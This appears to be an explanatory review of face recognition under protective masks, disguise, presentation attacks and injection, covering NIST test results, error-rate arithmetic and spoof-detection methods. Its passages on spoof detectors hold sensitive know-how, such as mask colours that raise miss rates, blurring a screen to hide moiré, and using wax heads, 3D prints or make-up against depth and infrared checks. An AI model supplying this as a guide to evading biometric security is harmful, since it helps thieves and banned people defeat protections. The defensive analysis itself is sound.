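# Face recognition under disguise and spoofing: what accuracy on masked faces leaves unsettled

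## How face recognition works and how it is attacked

Face recognition is the automated comparison of face images to establish who someone is. People use it to unlock phones, banks use it to let customers into their accounts, border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports, and casinos and police forces use it to scan entrances for particular people. The matcher is the part of the system that compares two face images and gives a similarity score.

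During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers adapted their matchers to people wearing protective masks (medical or cloth coverings of the nose and mouth), and error rates on these masked faces fell. But the wearers were honest users who wanted the camera to recognise them or did not care. Because of what the matcher computes, those error rates do not show how well a system performs against someone trying to defeat it.

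### From a face to a score

Software first finds the face in the picture, then rotates and crops it so that the eyes sit at fixed positions. A neural network converts the cropped image into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, typically a few hundred long. The individual numbers don't correspond to features such as nose length or eye colour. Training on many photographs of many people adjusts the network until pictures of the same person produce vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and pictures of different people produce vectors that point in different directions. The industry calls the stored vector a template.

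To compare two faces, the matcher compares their vectors. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

*s*(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Two photographs of one person almost never score exactly 1, because light, pose, age and the camera change the picture. The operator therefore picks a threshold *T* and treats every score at or above it as a match. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the same reason for a threshold in its login rules for federal agencies, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025). It adds that operators usually set the threshold to keep wrong acceptances rare, since a customer whom the system wrongly rejects can try again.

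The same matcher can be used for one-to-one verification or one-to-many identification. In verification, a person claims an identity, as a customer does when he opens his bank's app, and the matcher compares his face only with the template from the day he enrolled. In identification, the person claims no identity, so the system searches a list. A casino's system, for example, compares each face passing the door camera with every entry on a watchlist of banned players and raises an alert if any score reaches the threshold.

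False matches add up quickly when a casino compares each visitor's face with a list of banned players. If a stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any single entry, and we make the simplifying assumption that the comparisons are independent, his chance of triggering at least one alert against a list of 1,000 people is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 9.5%. The casino therefore needs a stricter threshold than a bank that compares each customer with a single entry, or its guards will stop too many people who aren't banned. But a stricter threshold also makes it easier for a banned player to avoid a match.

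### Error rates for people who do not cheat

A matcher can make two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that fall below it. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) expresses both as functions of the threshold, FMR(*T*) and FNMR(*T*). Raising *T* lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR. A figure for one means little without the other, so testers fix the FMR and report the resulting FNMR. For example, the vendor Neurotechnology quotes its result on visa photographs at an FMR of 0.0001%, or one in a million. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* likewise placed a new matcher in NIST's continuing test by its FNMR on police mugshots.

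The false match rate covers only comparisons between different people who make no effort to deceive. In the visa test that Neurotechnology describes, the testers compared every template with every other, without selecting pairs of the same sex or similar age, and called the comparisons "fully zero-effort". Temoshok and colleagues require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for every demographic group. This limit applies to a "zero-effort impostor attempt", in which someone shows his own unaltered face under another person's name. Their first reason for permitting biometrics only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or a security key, is that the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks".

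If a bank's face recognition has a false match rate of one in 10,000, about one in 10,000 random people who picked up a customer's phone would get in with their own face. That rate doesn't measure how often a thief would get in by holding up the customer's photograph. Social media and public websites are plentiful sources of such photographs, according to *Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems* (Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva, 2023), a review for the Alan Turing Institute. The simplest attack it describes needs one picture and a good printer.

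The false non-match rate similarly assumes good behaviour. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a multi-part standard, 30107, on attacks of this kind. In its part on testing, ISO/IEC (2023) notes that many accuracy tests assume cooperative subjects, whose mistakes come from inexperience or poor guidance. A lot of deliberate non-cooperation in the test group would make the measured rates "almost useless".

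### Covering, disguise, spoofing and injection

A face recognition system can receive something other than an ordinary bare face in four situations, which differ in the person's aim and method.

| Situation | At the bank login | At the casino's watchlist camera |
|---|---|---|
| Protective mask | A customer with a cold keeps his medical mask on and hopes the app will recognise him | A visitor wears a mask for his health and gives the camera no thought |
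| Deliberate disguise | A thief makes up his own face to resemble the customer's | A banned player puts on a false beard and dark glasses so that his entry will not match |
| Presentation attack (spoofing) | A thief holds a print of the customer's face, or a tablet showing it, in front of the phone | A banned player wears a silicone imitation mask that shows another face |
| Injection attack | A thief feeds a forged video of the customer into the app, and nothing passes before the lens | An accomplice replaces the camera's footage with a recording of an empty doorway |

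ISO/IEC 30107 defines a presentation attack as a "presentation to the biometric capture subsystem" made "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system" (ISO/IEC, 2023). In face recognition, the capture subsystem is the camera and whatever belongs to it. The attacker aims either for impersonation, where the system recognises him as somebody else, or for evasion, where it doesn't recognise him as anyone enrolled in it. The standard calls the first kind of attacker an impostor and the second a concealer. The attack instrument is whatever he uses, such as a print, a screen, an imitation mask, make-up or even an altered part of his own body.

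By that definition, a false beard worn to defeat a camera is a presentation attack aimed at evasion. Researchers have nevertheless tended to study disguise on its own. *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) treats disguise and presentation attacks under separate headings. There is a practical reason to separate them, since a beard leaves much of the wearer's own face in view and a better matcher might still recognise it, while a photograph of the bank's customer shows nothing of the thief. Make-up falls between the two, because the face underneath is real but the likeness on top can be somebody else's. Maple and colleagues report that a skilled make-up artist can produce very accurate replicas. They also describe a physical adversarial attack, in which the attacker prints or wears a pattern computed to make a matcher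 err. In their example, a printed sticker on the head stops the system from classifying the wearer correctly.

The definition depends on the person's goal, which a picture does not show. Singh and colleagues observe that sunglasses, hats and scarves can hide a face whether or not the wearer intends it. ISO/IEC likewise states in a note that presentation attack detection "cannot infer the biometric capture subject's intent". An honest visitor and a banned casino player in the same surgical mask look alike to any software. In NIST's test of software that looks for attacks, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) classified 1,209 pictures of people in ordinary protective masks as evasion. Treating masks as evasion may be sensible in a casino, but in a hospital lobby it would flag nearly everyone who follows the mask rules.

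ISO/IEC 30107 does not cover injection because it is limited to attacks at the capture device. NIST's glossary entry *injection attack* describes an attacker supplying untrusted biometric information or media, such as a forged video of a user, to a program or process. Ngan and colleagues consider personal devices a particular concern because software on them cannot readily tell a virtual camera from the physical one. As a defence, Temoshok and colleagues recommend checking the sensor, for example through cryptographic authentication, which does not depend on how the face looks. ISO/IEC has a proposed standard for injection, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies digital identity services, published assessment criteria in 2026 for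 NIST's revised guidelines, whose new requirements include injection detection.

### The spoof detector, a second decision

A matcher measures how similar two faces are, but it does not check whether the face in front of the camera is real. For that, a system needs a spoof detector, which is software or hardware that uses cues such as skin texture, depth or movement to judge whether a presentation is genuine, meaning that an honest user is showing their own face. The standards call a genuine presentation a "bona fide presentation" and the detector's task "presentation attack detection", or PAD. CITeR (2025), a US centre for research on identification technology, summarises the arrangement as "Comparison + Liveness", and its slides quote the security researcher Dorothy Denning, who wrote in 2001: "It is 'Liveness', not secrecy, that counts." A stolen photograph does no harm if the system can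 distinguish it from a live person.

The spoof detector has a threshold of its own. In the test by Ngan and colleagues, each algorithm returned a number between −1, certain that the image was genuine, and +1, certain that it was an attack. Two error rates follow from where the operator draws the line *T*:

- The attack miss rate is the share of attacks with one instrument that the detector passes as genuine, that is, whose score falls below *T*. The standard's abbreviation is APCER.
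- The false alarm rate is the share of genuine presentations that the detector calls attacks, with scores at or above *T*. The standard's abbreviation is BPCER.

A spoof detector tuned to raise fewer false alarms misses more attacks, and the right balance depends on where it is used. Ngan and colleagues contrast automated border gates, where nearly all travellers are honest and each false alarm takes up staff time, with access to bank accounts, where a missed attack costs money. They therefore report each algorithm's results twice, once with false alarms held at 1% and once with misses held at 1%.

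The miss rate is defined for one instrument at a time because an average across instruments can hide one that always works. ISO/IEC gives the example of two systems tested with ten instruments, each presented 100 times. System 1 stops every attack with nine of them and none with the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. System 2 stops 85% of the attacks with each instrument. System 1 has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth instrument can defeat it every time.

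To impersonate the bank's customer, an attack must get past the detector and also score above the matcher's threshold. The attack match rate is the share of impersonation attacks that the system accepts as the target. If a detector misses 10% of printed photographs and the matcher accepts 95% of those, the attack match rate of the whole system is 9.5%. Without a detector, the rate would be the share that the matcher alone accepts, which could be nearly all of them, so the rate can't be interpreted unless testers state which parts of the system they tested. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2019), the certification rules of an industry group for secure login, called this rate the "impostor attack presentation match rate" (IAPMR). The group's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) uses "accept" instead of "match" (IAPAR). ISO/IEC defines the newer term only for the full system.

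Temoshok and colleagues require a spoof detector wherever face recognition is part of a login, and recommend that testing show an attack match rate below 7%. That ceiling is 700 times higher than the one in 10,000 they require for strangers. The lower limit applies to people presenting their own faces, while the higher one applies to attackers presenting spoofs, so a customer who hears only the lower figure will overestimate how well the system resists spoofing.

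### How a successful attack appears in the records

When a banned player in a false beard walks past a casino camera, his face may score below the threshold against his own watchlist entry. The system then raises no alert and records the same result as it does for any visitor who is not on the list. Only someone who already knows who he is can see the error, and they would classify it as a false non-match, meaning that the matcher failed to connect two images of the same person. Bad lighting could have produced the same result. Partly for this reason, ISO/IEC keeps separate rates for successful concealment. Those rates measure the matcher and the spoof detector together, whereas a non-match rate measures only the comparison algorithm.

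The thief's photograph of the customer passes both decisions at the bank, and the log shows the customer accessing his account. The false match rate does not include this error, because it counts only strangers who are accepted when showing their own faces. The matcher was right in a narrow sense, since the picture does show the customer, but the system wrongly treated the picture as proof that he was present. Customers who are wrongly locked out often tell the bank within minutes, while an accepted photograph goes undetected until somebody notices that money is missing.

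### Three views and four questions

Views differ on what would protect face recognition systems. One is that matchers that learned to recognise people in protective masks will also learn to recognise people in disguise, until hiding from them becomes impractical. Another is that the matcher doesn't need to improve in this way, because a separate spoof detector can reject anything that isn't a live, genuine face. The sceptical view is that attackers will adapt to both, since they choose their method after the defender has built the system.

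Four questions divide them:

- Does a more accurate matcher resist spoofing better, or does it accept a good likeness all the more readily?
- Is a deliberate disguise the same problem for a matcher as a covered nose and mouth?
- Do spoof detectors recognise unseen attacks, whose instruments were absent from their training data?
- Do error rates from the laboratory predict how secure a system will be in use?

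## The case that better recognition will overcome disguise

A banned player in a false beard gets past a casino camera when the matcher makes a false non-match, which means it fails to match the player's face to the photo on file. Developers have spent years making that error rarer for honest people, and proponents of better matchers expect the same work to overcome disguise.

They argue that much of a face is redundant, since the brows, eyes, nose, mouth and jaw all help to distinguish a person and a matcher may not need all of them. If it can work from the eyes and forehead alone, the false beard is useless, and the player has to cover his eyes and then his forehead too. A guard will notice him without any software long before he has covered everything. On this view, each improvement in the matcher leaves fewer disguises that fool the camera and still look normal to the people in the room.

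The casino also gets many chances to recognize a player. Suppose a disguise keeps his score below the threshold in 60% of video frames. If the frames were independent, his chance of escaping recognition in ten of them would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. His real chance is higher, because he wears the same beard in every frame, and whatever lowers his score in one will tend to lower it in the next. But his head turns and the light changes, so a disguise that barely works in one frame may fail in another.

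The best evidence for this view comes from the pandemic. Face-matching algorithms at first did badly on masked faces, but some developers recovered most of the lost accuracy within months.

### Matchers from before the pandemic

Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, measured for NIST how much masks reduce the accuracy of face recognition. They tested 89 matchers that companies and a few universities had submitted before mid-March 2020, when no developer expected a test on masked faces. The pictures came from US immigration work. About 1 million were portraits from applications for immigration benefits, taken by staff in an interview room with dedicated lighting. Another 5.2 million were webcam pictures of travellers at the border, often badly lit or at an angle, with an average of only 38 pixels between the eyes. Each comparison paired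 a border picture with an application portrait, much as an officer compares a traveller with a passport.

Software added the masks digitally by locating points on each traveller's face and drawing a solid shape over the lower part. Wide masks spanned the full width of the face and came in three heights: below the nose, at the usual place on the nose, and close to the eyes. Round masks imitated the N95 type. The masks were light blue or black, and NIST counted nine variants in all.

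For each matcher, Ngan and colleagues found the threshold at which one in 100,000 comparisons between different barefaced people would produce a match. They kept the same threshold when they added masks, as a border agency would when travellers cover their faces.

The most accurate matchers failed to recognise about 0.3% of unmasked travellers. With the highest mask, which hides around 70% of the face, the best failed on about 5%, and many others that did well on bare faces failed on 20% to 50%. The median matcher's false non-match rate rose about 10-fold with the low mask, 25-fold with the medium mask and 36-fold with the high mask. Ngan and colleagues point out that a second attempt, the usual remedy for a wrong rejection, may not help if the matcher fails on masks systematically.

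Accuracy on bare faces was a poor guide to accuracy on masked ones. In late 2019, two companies, Deepglint and Dahua, entered matchers with almost identical false non-match rates on bare faces, 0.39% and 0.38%. With a wide, light-blue mask of medium height, Deepglint's matcher failed to match 2.4% of travellers and Dahua's failed to match 17.8%.

### The repair

In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (November 2020) added 65 newer matchers, for a total of 152. They used the same pictures and threshold rule, added red and white masks, and in some comparisons put masks on both pictures. The table gives false non-match rates for five developers they chose to illustrate the progress, with the wide, light-blue mask of medium height.

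| Developer | Older and newer version | Bare face, older → newer | Masked face, older → newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | October 2019, July 2020 | 1.11% → 0.48% | 64.7% → 5.4% |
| Tevian | September 2019, September 2020 | 0.61% → 0.38% | 50.4% → 5.5% |
| iQIYI | June 2019, July 2020 | 1.28% → 0.86% | 28.7% → 4.5% |
| Moontime | June 2019, July 2020 | 0.75% → 0.43% | 27.0% → 7.1% |
| VisionLabs | January 2020, July 2020 | 0.34% → 0.28% | 5.8% → 3.6% |

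Idemia's older matcher missed about two in three masked travellers, and its newer one missed about one in 19. Almost all of that gain came from comparing faces better. Ngan and colleagues separately counted how often a matcher could not produce a template, for instance because it had not found a face, and both Idemia versions failed this way on 0.7% of pictures with that mask.

These examples are hand-picked, and the field as a whole improved less. The medium mask multiplied the median false non-match rate by 27.7 among the older matchers and by 20.6 among the newer ones. A few developers got worse. Rank One's June 2020 entry missed 34.5% of masked travellers, and its November entry missed 54.5%. The pandemic entries mostly caught up with the best older matchers, but none beat the Deepglint matcher from 2019, which still had the lowest error rate with this mask in the November report.

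Deepglint's result still gives some support to the view that better matchers will overcome disguise. Its developers had submitted the matcher for ordinary border photographs, and it coped with masks that nobody had told them to expect. If general skill at recognising faces carried over to masks, it may also carry over to beards and scarves. Dahua's result counts against this, because its matcher was just as good on bare faces but did much worse on masked ones.

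### What the gains cost in false matches

Ngan and colleagues found that when only the traveller's picture had a mask, false match rates usually fell, by less than a factor of two. The rates could have risen, because a matcher that relies on less of the face might mistake one person for another more often.

However, most matchers accepted strangers 10 to 100 times as often at the same threshold when the faces in both pictures were masked. Only two matchers, one from Idemia and one from Pensees, kept a roughly constant false match rate across every combination of masked and bare faces.

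For a casino, this matters when the watchlist photograph shows a masked face. If one comparison in 100,000 produces a false match, and comparisons are again assumed to be independent, a stranger has about a 1% chance of triggering an alert against a list of 1,000 unmasked faces. If he and everyone on the list wore masks, the chance would be about 9.5% if the false match rate rose tenfold and about 63% if it rose a hundredfold. A stricter threshold would stop those alerts but let more banned players through.

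### Results since 2020

Ngan and colleagues estimated that the best matchers in late 2020 handled masked faces about as well as the best in mid-2017 had handled unmasked ones. Matchers have improved since. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a vendor's summary of NIST's continuing test as of December 2023, covers 263 submissions. The best had a false non-match rate of 0.60% on masked faces and 0.13% on unmasked ones. Neurotechnology came third on masked faces with 0.75%, so it had no reason to exaggerate the leading result, which was a competitor's.

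The comparison with 2020 is rough, because the 2023 figure is for a test with five variants of drawn mask, while Deepglint's 2.4% is for one. Neurotechnology also gives the false match rate as one in a million, ten times stricter than in the 2020 reports. That difference alone would make the improvement larger than the fall from 2.4% to 0.60% suggests. But the best error rate was still more than four times as high with a mask as without one.

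Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarises NIST's results on bare faces as of October 2026, listing one matcher for each of 451 developers. In comparisons of visa photographs with border pictures, the lowest false non-match rate is 0.14% and the median is 0.78%. None of the six scenarios NIST reports in that test involves masks, so the figures from 2023 remain more useful for masked faces.

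Two of the six scenarios are relevant to disguise because they involve things a person can do without putting anything on. In one, the faces in the border picture and the visa photograph point at least 45 degrees apart. The best matcher misses only 0.24% of these pairs, which is encouraging for recognising people who look away from the camera, but the median matcher misses 3.85%.

The other scenario compares border pictures with pictures from unattended kiosks, where many people look down and some faces are partly out of the frame. The best matcher misses 3.34% and the median matcher 13.17%, at a looser threshold than in the border tests. These people wore no masks and were cooperating, yet the best matcher failed on them more than five times as often as the best one in 2023 failed on drawn masks. The picture sets differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a poorly placed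 camera in a casino can reduce recognition accuracy more than a customer's medical mask can.

NIST has a separate test for the casino's task, searching a list. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its matcher had achieved "top performance" on that test, but this is the company's account of its own ranking. A high rank by itself is also weak evidence about disguise, since it compares a matcher with its competitors on whatever pictures the test contains.

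### How a matcher learns to ignore a mask

NIST treats each matcher as a black box, and Ngan and colleagues did not know which ones the developers had designed to handle masks, so the gains in the table can't be traced to particular techniques. But the common techniques are well known, and they give an optimist reason to expect the gains to extend beyond masks.

The simplest way to improve recognition of masked faces is to train on synthetic masks. A developer already has a large collection of photographs labelled by person. Software finds the eyes, nose and chin in each one and draws a mask in the right place. The labels stay the same, so the developer gets millions of masked faces without photographing anyone. Training pairs images of the same woman with and without a mask, and penalises the network whenever it classifies her as two people. The developer can vary the colour and height of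 the mask so that the network doesn't depend on one particular design.

NIST drew its test masks in much the same way, and Ngan and colleagues published the exact facial points they used, so a developer could have trained on close copies of the test. There is no evidence that anyone did, but a matcher that does well on drawn masks may do so partly because it was trained on many of them.

Another technique gives more weight to the area around the eyes, which the literature calls the periocular region. Suppose a matcher scores the upper and lower halves of the face separately and adds the results, with a weight *w* on the upper half:

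*s* = *w* · *s*(upper) + (1 − *w*) · *s*(lower)

A customer in a medical mask scores 0.8 on the upper half of his face and 0.1 on the lower half, where the matcher is comparing cloth with a mouth. With equal weights his total is 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so the system rejects him. With a weight of *w* = 0.9 on the upper half, his total is 0.73 and the system accepts him. But it now also accepts his barefaced brother, who has similar eyes (0.7) and a very different mouth and jaw (0.1), because the brother's total rises from 0.40 to 0.64.

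The weight should therefore depend on whether there is a mask in the picture. Ngan and colleagues sketch a system that first checks for a mask. It stores templates of both the whole face and the eye region from a bare face, but only an eye-region template from a masked face. It compares whole faces when both pictures show bare faces, and eye regions otherwise. The brother is again at a disadvantage when he shows his whole face, but he could put on a mask so that the system compares only his eyes.

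The remaining technique changes the loss, which is the number that training tries to make small. One well-known example is the triplet loss. It takes three pictures at a time: an anchor *a*, a second picture *p* of the same person, and a picture *n* of somebody else. To teach a matcher about masks, the developer can use a bare photograph of Anna as the anchor, a masked photograph of Anna as *p* and a masked photograph of Ben as *n*. With *s* as the cosine score, the loss is

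*L* = max(0, *s*(*a*, *n*) − *s*(*a*, *p*) + *m*)

The margin *m* is the lead that the developer wants the right person to have over the wrong one. Let *m* be 0.2, and give the vectors two numbers each instead of several hundred. Before training, the network produces these:

- Anna without a mask: *a* = (1, 0)
- Anna with a mask: *p* = (0.6, 0.8)
- Ben with a mask: *n* = (0.5, 0.87)

All three vectors have a length of about 1, so the cosine of any two is approximately their dot product. Anna's two pictures score 0.6 against each other, and her unmasked picture scores 0.5 against Ben's. If the threshold is 0.7, the matcher rejects Anna when she wears a mask. The loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1. Because the loss is above zero, training adjusts the network to raise Anna's score and lower Ben's.

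After many such steps, the masked Anna might be at (0.8, 0.6) and the masked Ben at (0.28, 0.96). Anna's pictures now score 0.8 against each other, so the matcher accepts her. Ben scores 0.28. The sum inside the brackets is 0.28 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −0.32, so the loss is zero and this triplet no longer changes the network.

Before training, the pictures of Anna and Ben in their masks scored about 0.99 against each other, because the network's output mostly reflected the masks. After training, they still score 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.80, which is above the threshold. The loss never compared *p* with *n*, so it did not directly penalize their similarity. This may partly explain why most matchers in the 2020 test confused strangers much more often when both wore masks. A developer can correct the problem by adding triplets in which the anchor also wears a mask.

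The formula is not specific to masks. A developer who can draw a mask on a photograph can also draw a beard, a scarf or dark glasses, and train the network to match those pictures to the bare-faced ones. This is probably the best technical argument that matchers will overcome disguise, because developers can make training pictures for each new covering, though they have to know what to draw.

### Real masks and telephones

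Some later work moved from drawn masks to real ones. In 2021 the International Joint Conference on Biometrics hosted a masked face recognition competition, and its organisers tested the entries on photographs of people wearing protective masks. That removed one weakness of the NIST tests, but the people photographed were still cooperating.

In 2022 Apple let owners of the iPhone 12 and later models unlock their phones while wearing a protective mask, using the features around the eyes. NIST's error rates don't carry over to this feature, because Apple's Face ID also measures the depth of the face with infrared light, while the NIST tests used ordinary photographs.

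The warning about two masked pictures does matter for phones in general. In the press release on its November report, which Lab Manager reprinted, NIST said that a stranger would be far more likely to unlock a phone if the stored image showed a masked person. Phone owners can avoid that problem by enrolling with a bare face, but a casino often has to use whatever photograph of a banned player it can find.

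### What the masked-face tests left out

NIST's pictures showed immigration applicants and travellers who mostly looked at the camera as asked. Ngan and colleagues distinguish this from earlier research on covered faces, which dealt with crime scenes and people trying to evade recognition. They say they did not test uncooperative subjects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* makes the same distinction for the whole field. It reports that errors occur about once in 1,000 attempts under good conditions, but that accuracy on uncooperative people in surveillance pictures is much lower and harder to measure.

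The drawn masks were also simpler than real ones. They followed the contours of each face, whereas a mass-produced mask may gape or slip. A real dark mask can make the camera brighten the whole picture and overexpose the skin around the eyes, which the matcher needs. Every test mask had a single colour, which left out patterned fabrics and masks advertised as a way to thwart face recognition. Ngan and colleagues added no glasses either. Some travellers wore their own, but nobody measured the effect of wearing a mask with dark glasses, which is probably the first combination a banned player would think of.

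The tests contained no spoofs. Each border picture showed the traveller's own face under the drawn mask, so a bank can't use the results to predict how its matcher would treat a printed photo or a mask imitating someone's face. Researchers have had to study spoofs of masked faces separately. They have also run separate tests on disguised faces, where the covering isn't always in the same place.

An average over many honest travellers is a fair summary of how often the system will fail them, because they choose their masks without considering the matcher. A banned player, however, can choose the mask that works best. Tevian's newer matcher missed 5.5% of travellers in a light-blue mask of medium height, 12.8% in the same mask in black and 14.4% in red. Ngan and colleagues could not explain why colour mattered, but a player who discovered the effect could use it without understanding it. Changing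 from a light-blue mask to a red one would make him more than twice as likely to get past that matcher.

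## The case that a separate spoof detector is enough

A player who wears a red mask to get past a casino camera exploits a weakness in the matcher, which its developer can correct through training. But when a thief holds a bank customer's photograph up to a phone, the photograph shows the right face, so there is no reason to expect a better matcher to give it a lower score. Proponents of spoof detectors conclude that spoofing is a separate detection problem that the matcher does not have to solve.

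Proponents think engineering is containing the problem because attack instruments differ physically from faces. Paper is flat, a screen emits light, and silicone has no blood in it. A thief has to hide every difference that a bank measures, and the bank can keep adding measurements. Suppose it runs three detectors, each of which misses 10% of attacks and falsely flags 1% of honest customers, and it rejects anyone flagged by at least one. If the detectors' errors were independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attacks would get through, while false alarms would rise to about 3%. Real errors overlap, because a mask that looks like skin in a photograph probably has the right shape too. But combining detectors still helps the bank as long as they measure different things.

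### Texture and screen patterns

The cheapest detectors use only the picture the camera has already taken, which they search for traces of printing, such as ink dots, blur and washed-out colours. A common method, the local binary pattern, compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and writes 1 for a neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for a darker one. If a pixel has a brightness of 90 and its neighbours, read clockwise, have 95, 88, 91, 70, 60, 92, 93 and 85, its code is 10100110, or 166 in decimal. The software counts how often each of the 256 possible codes occurs in the face, and a classifier learns which mix of codes is typical of skin and which of paper.

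When a screen's pixel grid does not line up with the camera's, stripes called moiré appear in the image. If the screen's grid repeats 0.9 times per camera pixel, the camera records a false pattern that repeats 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 times per pixel, or one stripe every ten pixels. A thief can remove the stripes by holding the tablet slightly out of focus, but the blur may trigger a texture detector. A better print or a sharper screen helps him get past both moiré and texture detectors.

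Imitation masks have no ink dots or pixels for a detector to find. *Spoofing and Anti-Spoofing with Wax Figure Faces* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier tests on 12 imitation masks from two manufacturers. Detectors that used local binary patterns generalised poorly when the masks' appearance changed.

### Networks that label each patch

A neural network can learn how skin differs from an imitation without being programmed to look for dots or stripes. But it may learn the wrong difference. If most of the attacks in its training pictures show fingers around the edge of a tablet, the network can do well in training by detecting the fingers.

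Developers can discourage this by dividing the face into patches and training the network to label each one. A patch of cheek contains no fingers, so the network has to judge it by its material. Patches also help with attacks that cover only part of the face. Suppose the network scores each of 100 patches from 0 for skin to 1 for an imitation, and a thief wears a strip of paper, printed with the customer's eyes, that fills eight of them. The average score is 0.08, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 accepts him. Using the highest score, which is 1, catches him but may also reject an honest customer because a lamp is reflecting off his forehead. Averaging the ten highest scores gives 0.8, which is still above the threshold, and is less sensitive to one bad patch.

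A good silicone imitation mask defeats this approach, because it can have pores and uneven colouring in every patch. Jia and colleagues cite a network that made no errors on a database of 17 imitation masks, but that is too few to show how well it would work on others.

### Movement and challenges

When someone turns their head, the tip of the nose moves further across the picture than the cheeks do. The points on a flat print all move as one plane, so software that tracks them can tell a print from a face. The software can also check for a blink, though a thief can get around that test by playing a video of the customer.

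The usual defence against a recording is challenge-response, in which the app asks for movements the thief could not have predicted. If it asks for three movements, each picked at random from four, there are 64 possible sequences, so a recording has a 1 in 64 (1.6%) chance of showing the right one. Three attempts raise that chance to about 4.6%. Some phones use light as the challenge, flashing a random series of colours on the screen and checking that the colours reflected from the face change to match.

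Neither kind of challenge works well against an imitation mask with holes for the eyes and mouth, because the thief can blink and turn his head on request and the coloured light falls on a solid object. Software that animates the customer's photograph in real time can also follow instructions, although the thief still has to get the resulting video in front of the camera.

### Pulse

With each heartbeat, blood fills the small vessels of the face and the skin absorbs slightly more light, especially green light. People can't see the change, but software can detect it by averaging the green values of thousands of pixels on the cheeks and forehead in each video frame. It then splits the signal into frequencies and looks for a peak between about 0.7 and 4 hertz, the range of the human pulse. A customer whose heart beats 72 times a minute produces a peak at 1.2 hertz, which a printed photo lacks.

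Measuring a pulse from video takes time. A five-second video can separate two frequencies only if they are at least about 1/5 hertz, or 12 beats a minute, apart. A 25-second video reduces that to 2.4 beats a minute and makes a real peak easier to tell from noise, but few customers will hold still that long. Movement, flickering lamps and heavy video compression can all hide an honest customer's pulse.

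According to Jia and colleagues, detectors that use signs of life such as a pulse have done very well at telling real faces from imitation masks, which cover the skin. They are weaker against a good video of the customer, because the recording may contain his pulse. Thin make-up may also let the thief's own pulse show through.

### Depth, and why wax figures matter

A depth sensor measures how far each part of the face is from the camera. One type sends out a pulse of light and times its return. The distance is *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time. If the tip of the nose is 3 cm closer than the cheeks, its light returns 0.2 billionths of a second earlier. Other sensors project a pattern of dots and calculate the distance from how far each dot has shifted. Both types measure a print or a tablet as flat, and a bent print as a curve without a nose. A depth sensor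 therefore stops the attacks that need the least money and skill.

It does much less against an object with the right shape. Jia and colleagues describe a research database whose makers printed 26 face models on two 3D printers that cost about €1,000 and €2,000. They also list real systems fooled by such objects, including Android phones that accepted a 3D-printed head and an airport security system that accepted a silicone imitation mask.

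Wax figures are an extreme case. Jia and colleagues collected 2,300 pairs of pictures of 745 people, each pair showing a real face and its wax copy. In 1,300 pairs, a celebrity and their wax figure appear in the same scene, as at an unveiling, so differences in lighting or camera don't reveal which is wax. The researchers report that the figures could spoof three popular face recognition systems. Their own spoof detector combined the votes of two neural networks and a texture method. The mean of its attack miss rate and false alarm rate was 11.73%, a lower error than human judges had.

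All of these pictures were ordinary colour photographs, so the experiment did not include a depth sensor. But a life-size wax head has its nose, brow and jaw in the right places, so a sensor that checks only for those should accept it. A close-fitting imitation mask should also pass, and it moves with the wearer. A wax head would attract attention in a bank branch, but a thief could use one to unlock a phone at home.

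### Near- and short-wave infrared

Near-infrared light lies just beyond visible red. Most screens emit very little of it, so a tablet displaying the customer's face appears dark in a near-infrared image. Many coloured inks also fade at these wavelengths, but black toner often remains visible, so a thief can choose a printer that uses it.

Imitation masks require a finer comparison. Jia and colleagues describe an early detector that measured how brightly a face appeared at two wavelengths. The value at 850 nanometres distinguished skin from silicone, latex and a skin-like gel, while the value at 685 nanometres accounted for differences in skin colour. Each face became a point on a graph with two axes, and a method called Fisher's linear discriminant found the straight line that best separated skin from imitations:

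*w*₁ · *r*(850) + *w*₂ · *r*(685) = *T*

Here *r* is the brightness at each wavelength, and the software learns the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. The detector classified 97.78% of cases correctly, but only on its developers' own data. It would miss an imitation mask made from a material that falls on the skin side of the line.

Short-wave infrared, at wavelengths above roughly 1,000 nanometres, gives a clearer signal. Water absorbs much of the light near 1,450 nanometres, so skin of any colour looks dark, while dry silicone, resin and paper look brighter. Skin's dark appearance is hard to fake, so an attacker does better to leave their own skin exposed and change their appearance with make-up or small attachments. The other obstacle is cost, because ordinary camera chips do not respond to these wavelengths and a phone would need an additional sensor.

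### NIST's test of 2023

Banks and border agencies often have only an ordinary picture to work with. In a public test in 2023, Ngan and colleagues ran 82 algorithms that use only such pictures, from 45 developers. All of them looked for impersonation, and 27 also looked for evasion. The test set contained about 20,000 attacks with nine types of instrument and 21,000 genuine presentations, nearly all of them still pictures.

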